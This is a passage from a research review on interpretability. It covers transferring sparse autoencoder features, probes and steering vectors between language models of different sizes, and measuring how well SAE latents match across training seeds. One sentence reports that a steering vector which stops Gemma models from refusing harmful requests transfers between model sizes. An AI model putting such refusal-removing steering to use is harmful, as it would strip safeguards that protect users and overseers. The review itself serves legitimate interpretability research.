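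A transferred SAE is still a useful starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia 160M from random weights and from transferred ones. The SAEs that started from transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance. This figure includes the computation used to train the maps, which was about 1% of that for a full SAE run, but it assumes that an SAE for the small model already exists. For small dictionaries, training the maps took more computation than the transfer saved. Latents also moved less from their starting directions than in the runs from random weights, so many of the transferred directions were already roughly right.

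### Structural and semantic features

To find out which features transfer, Chen and colleagues sorted the small model's latents into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in a set five times, changing the content but keeping the structure. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, as a latent for the last comma in a list would. They called the rest semantic, such as a latent for food.

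Chen and colleagues then measured how much each latent contributed to predicting the next token, before and after transfer, and correlated the two measurements across many tokens. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models might use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings and represent the basic structure of language in much the same way as smaller models.

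Frequency could also explain this. The maps minimize squared error over all tokens, so errors in a direction that rarely matters add little to the total. A latent for commas probably affects many more tokens than a latent for some specific topic. Also, every latent in this test came from the small model, so poor transfer can't mean the small model lacked the feature.

Language steering gave similarly divided results. Chen and colleagues built a steering vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on the other language. They pushed Gemma's activations along this vector and counted how often the model answered English prompts in the target language. Without steering, it almost never did. The table shows the percentage of such answers for six of the languages, using each model's own vector and the one transferred from the other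 model:

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The Czech and Greek results are the most informative. Both models have a direction that makes them write Czech, but the maps fail to connect the two, so the problem must lie in how the models represent the feature or in the maps themselves. The maps are a likely cause, because their training text was mostly English and transfer worked better for languages that were more common in that text. The French row shows that a model's own vector isn't always a good benchmark, since the 9B model responded much better to the vector from the 2B model.

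Results from probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) are also evidence that the map fits. On most of eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's latents did much better than the random-latent baseline when applied to Pythia 160M's mapped activations. The exceptions were tasks about programming languages and natural languages. A probe retrained on the same transferred latents almost matched one built on Pythia 160M's own SAE, so the mapping had preserved the information even where the original probe no longer worked.

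### Steering larger models

Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between models of different sizes without using hidden activations. They fitted it by least squares to the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, which have similar relative positions in models of the same family. They then used the map to transfer steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model. On questions with two possible answers, the transferred vectors mostly changed the 8B model's choices in the same way as its own vectors. Vectors for toxic language also worked between different sizes of GPT-2.

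This works because a shift towards certain tokens in a middle layer can persist until the output. For example, the tokens closest to the reversed vector for short-sighted choices included "wait" both before and after transfer. A vector that mainly promotes certain words may therefore transfer well, even if other features in the same layer wouldn't.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map relates the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They trained maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A vector that stopped either model from refusing harmful requests had the same effect on the other once mapped. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the 9B model responded similarly to its own vectors and to those mapped from the 2B model.

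They also predicted the 2B model's SAE directions from the 9B model's, and took the low error as strong evidence for a shared space. But they paired the latents by their position in the two dictionaries, which is arbitrary for separately trained SAEs. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, was about 114. The 16,384 directions have length one, so predicting zero for each would give an error of 128. A fit with 3,584 unrelated predictors would reduce this to about 113 by chance. The result gives no evidence that the two dictionaries are related.

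*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest gap in model size. Vitenko built a steering vector in Qwen3 1.7B that discourages the model from stopping to double-check its reasoning, then used affine maps to transfer it to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. On 400 maths questions, the vector shortened the larger models' output by 30% to 35%, about as much as in the 1.7B model. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the output slightly longer, so the maps alone didn't cause the shortening. The transferred vector also worked better than comparable ones that Vitenko built directly from the activations of two of the larger models. On harder competition problems, however, it lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points.

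Steering can succeed even when the map is inaccurate. If a transferred vector has a cosine of only 0.5 with the ideal one, doubling its strength gives the full push in the right direction, plus a push in other directions that may do little harm. Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each model. This can explain why steering vectors often transfer almost perfectly while a transferred SAE, which has to reconstruct the whole activation, leaves 42% of the variance unexplained.

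### Across model families

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) limited this problem by comparing vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. The study moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Moving a steering vector requires a map from its original model to the target model. A probe reads activations, so moving it requires a map from the target model's activations back to those of its original model.

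Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the accuracy above chance that the target model's own probes achieved. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. The maps again worked better on text like their training text, explaining 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text of that kind but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

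If the angles between features stay the same from one model to another, a rotation should transfer the features about as well as any linear map. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this for words. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words. The transferred directions steered the target model 92% as well as directions from the best linear map, so for words, most of the useful structure is in angles that the models share.

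This experiment paired models of similar size from different families, ranging from about 1 to 13 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about large differences in width. The smallest models may be the hardest to match. In a separate comparison of 23 models, the angles between word directions agreed more across families as model size increased to about a billion parameters, and agreement then levelled off.

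Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, are more sceptical about shared structure in middle layers. They mapped one model's activations into another and read them with the second model's output layer. Between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 58% to 70% with the last layer but 0% with middle layers. But the test appears to send the mapped activation straight to the output layer, which normally receives only final activations, so even a perfect map from a middle layer could fail. Chen and colleagues let the remaining layers run, and their maps between middle layers worked much better, though only within a model family.

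Gorbett and Jana also found that transfer works better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. With Llama 3 8B's activations, the 1B model's output layer answered 58 of 100 questions correctly, the same as the 8B model on its own. With the 1B model's activations, the 8B model's output layer answered 36 correctly, fewer than the 42 the 1B model answered on its own.

### Absent or entangled?

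These results show that the models share much of their linear structure, especially for common features. If their arrangements were unrelated, a linear map would carry almost nothing between them. It's harder to say why the remaining features fail to transfer. The small model may lack them, or it may represent them in overlapping directions that a linear map can't separate.

A feature can also seem absent because it is in a different layer. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, studied the keys and values that a model's attention layers store for each earlier token. They used a linear map to predict a larger model's keys and values from a smaller model's. When they predicted Qwen3 32B from Qwen3 14B, the smaller model's best single layer explained 56% of the variance in the keys and 32% in the values. Using several of its layers raised these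 figures to 79% and 65%, which means that much of what seemed missing from one layer was available in others.

Heo and colleagues also had the larger model answer questions using the predicted keys and values. It kept 98% of its normal accuracy in the Qwen3 pair and 73% from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, but only 42% from Ministral 3 8B to 14B, even though the Ministral models are much closer in size than the Llama models. For the difficult Ministral pairs, replacing the linear map with a small neural network recovered up to 37 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark. A nonlinear map can't add information about the text that the smaller model lacks, so the smaller model must have contained at least some of what the linear map lost. But Heo and colleagues attribute the gain to errors moving into directions that attention mostly ignores, which could happen without the network separating any overlapping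 features.

The failure of a nonlinear map doesn't prove that no mapping exists either, because nonlinear maps are harder to train. *BridgeKV* (2026), which transfers keys and values from a large model to a small one, explains that a nonlinear map has to learn the basic alignment and the corrections to it at the same time. It therefore starts with a linear map and introduces the nonlinear part gradually.

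Bello and colleagues found a possible sign of entanglement when they predicted Gemma 2 9B's activations from the 2B model's SAE latents instead of from its raw activations. Steering worked better for the three latents they tried (capital letters, dogs and French). This may be because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so it can separate features that overlap. But the improvement could also come from avoiding the rank limit, because the SAE has more latents than the 9B model has dimensions.

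Mapping activations between models can lose much of their variance even when the models are equally wide. Vitenko mapped the activations of two larger models into the 1.7B model's space and back. The round trip kept 58% of the variance for Qwen3 8B, which is twice as wide as the 1.7B model, and 69% for Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has the same width as the 1.7B model and so faced no rank limit. The 30B model gets its extra parameters from many parallel subnetworks, of which each token uses only a few. Vitenko fitted the two maps separately, without an inversion penalty, so some of the loss is the shrinkage that occurs when each model's activations predict the other's imperfectly.

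## Matching dictionary features one by one

When Chen and colleagues moved a small model's dictionary into a larger model, every transferred latent had a known counterpart. Training an SAE on each model separately and then matching their latents is a harder test, because even two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model with different random seeds learn many latents that don't match. A match rate between models therefore means little unless it is compared with the match rate between SAEs trained on the same model.

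### The seed baseline

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30% of their latents when trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% when trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M.

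These figures depend on how researchers pair the latents. A latent's position in its dictionary is arbitrary, so they have to search for its counterpart. They can take the most similar latent in the other dictionary, but then several latents may share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.85 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. The algorithm pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2, because 0.85 + 0.80 is more than 0.90 + 0.30.

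The algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles it, so researchers also need a similarity threshold. Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation, and once on the encoder directions, which it uses to detect each latent. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Matches this close don't arise by chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.15 at a width of 768. Pairing each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, instead of matching them one to one, left the shared fraction almost unchanged.

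Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched latents can have a clear meaning. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The higher share in the smaller model isn't clean evidence about the effect of model width, because Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries for wider models, and they found that larger dictionaries agree less even on a single model. Agreement also fell with more active latents per token and rose with longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalizes total activation, agreed more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents.

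Other choices can move the baseline much further. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two latents as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine was at least 0.7. SAEs with different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their latents, yet SAEs trained on a model before and after light pruning, which sets some of the model's weights to zero, shared 50% to 80%. Changing the model is unlikely to have made the dictionaries agree more, so the SAEs in the pruning comparison probably started from the same seed. A comparison between model widths could have the opposite problem if researchers used different seeds across widths but took their baseline from SAEs with a common starting point.

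### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other 95. They counted a latent as reappearing if the other SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

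The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run. To see how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with any seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane almost equally well. SAEs that tile a circle have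 the same problem. The experiment shows that this mechanism can make latents unstable, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a language model.

A comparison between a narrow and a wide model could therefore find no match for an entire group of latents even though both models contain the same subspace. Matching whole groups would avoid this error, but researchers would first have to know which latents belong together.

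Suvorikova and colleagues also found that weak latents cause much of the disagreement between seeds. They ranked latents by energy, the average squared activation, in three models of width 768. The weakest latents, which together held 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement. The strongest, which together held half of the energy, accounted for only 16% to 29%. Two dictionaries therefore look more different when the match rate counts all latents equally than when it weights them by energy.

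### How strict should a match be?

SAEs can perform almost equally well without having the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. The table shows how many latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and how many also passed the 0.7 threshold in both:

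| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. At 5 million tokens, two BatchTopK dictionaries share an estimated two thirds of their latents under one matching rule and almost none under another.

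The looser rule is risky. In one pair that passes it, the latent from the small run responds to the word "average" and its partner responds to mathematical formatting, and the average of their encoder and decoder cosines is below 0.2. Both latents are at position 2782 in their dictionaries, and the latents in another of the three example pairs also share a position. This suggests that the SAEs started with the same weights. If so, some of the agreement may come from those weights rather than from a common feature.

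Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent among several partners instead of choosing between match and no match. They treat each latent's share of the total energy as mass. An optimal transport plan then moves all the mass from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between latents that fire together. They add a penalty that spreads the mass a little more evenly.

In a small model trained on children's stories, two SAEs each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The transport plan moved about 99% of one latent's mass to the other, but this made up only 55% of the receiving latent's mass, and the rest came from other latents. One-to-one matching would either pair the two latents, ignoring the other latents' contributions, or leave them unmatched. Because the costs depend only on activations, the same method could compare models of different widths, though Suvorikova and colleagues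 applied it only to SAEs from the same layer of the same model.

Researchers can also test whether matched latents have similar effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test. The share that passed was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

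Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Comparing activations can fail to match the narrower latents to the original, even in the idealized split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, where all the latents have the same decoder direction. Comparing decoder directions would match every one of them, but directions can't be compared directly between models of different widths.

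In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing in some cases because a more specific latent covers them. For example, an SAE may have one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the SAE adds the direction for the letter L to the "lion" latent, the general latent no longer needs to fire on "lion", so the SAE can use one fewer active latent. If the general latent loses a fraction φ of its energy this way and is otherwise unchanged, its activation similarity to an intact counterpart is √(1 − φ), which falls below 0.7 once φ exceeds about half.

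The specific latent's direction changes too. If it becomes an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one for "lion" and one for the letter, its cosine with the pure "lion" direction is 0.71.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption causes most of the disagreement between seeds. Absorption tends to increase with longer training, but their SAEs agreed more after longer training.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is more optimistic about larger dictionaries. It argues that they mainly add rarer features to the common ones that smaller dictionaries already contain, as long as the number of active latents is suitable. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the directions for Gemini Embedding 2 and 69% for Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B had a match,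 with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. Comparing activations instead gave 60% and 66%.

The experiment varies the dictionary but keeps each embedding model's width fixed, at 3,072 for Gemini and 4,096 for Nemotron, so it doesn't show whether the features persist when the model gets wider. The dictionaries whose latents persisted were also small, with no more than 1.3 latents per dimension. This may help explain why agreement was much higher than between the two Llama 3 8B dictionaries, which had 32 latents per dimension.

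Some of the splitting reversed as the dictionaries grew. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, a latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the test inputs with the prefix "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24%. A separate "ab" latent fired instead, and its direction was a mixture of the directions for "ab" and "a". In the largest dictionaries, latents for the general prefix worked better again. The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones.

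Two SAEs with the same dictionary size can still split features differently if they have different numbers of active latents. If the latents from a narrow and a wide model fail to match for this reason, the SAEs caused the mismatch, regardless of the angles between the models' own features.

### Pairs across model sizes

Lan and colleagues paired latents by activation before comparing their relative positions, using 30,000 tokens of web text for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma. They then filtered the pairs. When they compared layer 3 of Pythia 70M with layer 5 of Pythia 160M, they started with 32,768 latents in each model. Removing those that responded to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens left 8,170, and removing pairs that shared a partner left 4,796, or 15%. Most of the main comparisons kept 10% to 30% of the pairs.

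The 15% is not a match rate, because the filter can remove a comma latent that has an excellent counterpart and keep a pair whose activation correlation is only slightly above 0.1.

They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs using two scores:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions. It then finds linear combinations of the coordinates in each space that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, and averages these correlations.
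- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the latents within each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

SVCCA scores can be high even if one space is a stretched version of the other, so a high score doesn't show that the angles between features are the same in both. RSA comes closer to comparing Gram matrices, because the distance between two unit vectors depends only on their cosine similarity.

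Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, used the same approach on more layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The table compares their best scores with those of Lan and colleagues, including two comparisons between models of equal width:

| Models | Widths | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Lan and colleagues) | 2,304 and 3,584 | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
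| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Son and colleagues) | 2,304 and 3,584 | 14 and 19 | — | 0.73 | up to 0.22 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | 2,048 | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.30 | — |

Random pairings of the same latents scored far lower. For layers 11 and 21 of the Gemma 2 models, they averaged 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA. Son and colleagues found SVCCA scores of 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairings. The paired latents therefore have related arrangements in the two models, despite the difference in width.

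The RSA scores are low, so it is less clear how closely the feature arrangements are related. The correlation between the two Gemma 2 models' cosines would be about 0.80 under the √(m₁/m₂) rule for evenly spread, nested arrangements, but the measured value is about a quarter of that. Most of the shortfall probably comes from something other than width, such as noise in the SAEs. The two Gemma 1 models have the same width, and one is a fine-tuned version of the other, yet their RSA score is only 0.25.

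The Llama comparison supports the same conclusion. The Llama models have the same width, but their SVCCA score is less than half the score for the Gemma 2 2B and 9B pair. However, the Llama result comes from a late layer, where scores tend to be lower, and the two dictionaries differ in size and type. Son and colleagues found SVCCA scores of 0.64 to 0.71 for many pairs of middle layers but only about 0.35 for early ones, so the choice of layers alone can halve the score.

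As a control, Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. For two SAEs on Pythia 70M, SVCCA between the same layers averaged only 0.38, and typically only 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filters in experiments with these SAEs. The researchers had trained them on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs they used elsewhere. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, SAEs from two seeds scored 0.94, with 13,073 of 16,384 latents kept. That score was 0.80 before the researchers removed latents for full stops and padding. Two poorly trained SAEs on one model can therefore score as less similar than two good SAEs on models of different widths.

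The public SAEs for Gemma 2 can't provide the missing baseline. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs started from the same seed.

Some groups of latents kept their relative positions much better than others. Between layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, Lan and colleagues found an RSA score of 0.76 for month names, 0.46 for emotions and 0.10 for countries. The high score for months fits the toy models, in which strong correlations in the data determine how features are arranged. But the group had 32 latents for 12 months. If several latents stood for the same month and lay close together in both models, that alone would raise the score.

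These tests also provide little evidence about rare features. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 would fire only about 22 times in the Gemma sample, so its correlation would be noisy. In the toy models, rare features are the ones a narrow model is most likely to drop or crowd together, so the tests have the least data on the features that width should affect most.

### The missing experiment

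None of these studies isolates model width. Gemma 2 9B is wider than the 2B model, but it also has 42 layers instead of 26. Pythia 160M has twice as many layers as Pythia 70M. A controlled experiment would train several models at each width, with the same depth, tokenizer, data and data order throughout.

Keeping the dictionary size fixed gives the wider model fewer latents per dimension, while scaling it with the width changes how finely the SAE divides features. Researchers would have to try both, using well-trained SAEs with comparable numbers of active latents. In one test, Lan and colleagues scaled the dictionary with the width, comparing 16,000 latents for Pythia 70M with 24,000 for Pythia 160M, and 32,000 with 49,000 for the same two models. They saw no clear trend, but their SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens.

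The experiment would then apply one matching rule to three kinds of pairs:

- SAEs with different seeds on the same model
- SAEs on models of the same width that started from different seeds
- SAEs on models of different widths

The matching rule would have to use the features' activations or their effects on the output. The 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found can't serve as the baseline, because both figures depend on cosines between directions in a single space.

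Suppose the match rates were 60% for the same model, 45% for the same width and 40% across widths. Then 60% of latents would have no match across widths, but only 5 of those 60 percentage points could be attributed to the change in width. The rest would come from the dictionaries and from ordinary variation between training runs. A nonlinear readout of the narrow model could help show whether those 5 points were missing features or a change in geometry.

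The closest thing to a seed baseline at different widths comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who measured stability in three models with the same dictionary size. With 16,384 latents, the results across three layers of each model were:

| Model | Width | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 34–48% | 3–22% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 42–51% | 6–14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 56–68% | 0.5–4% |

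Gemma, the widest model, had the most stable latents. Its lower number of latents per dimension doesn't fully explain this, because 48% to 59% of its latents were still stable when it had 65,536 of them, or 28 per dimension compared with 21 for the other two models. But Gemma differs from the other models in depth, design and training data, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't match latents between the models. The two models of width 768 also differ from each other, and in GPT-2 the stable share rises from 34% in layer 4 to 48% in layer 10. Researchers would therefore need to measure the baseline for each model and layer they compare.
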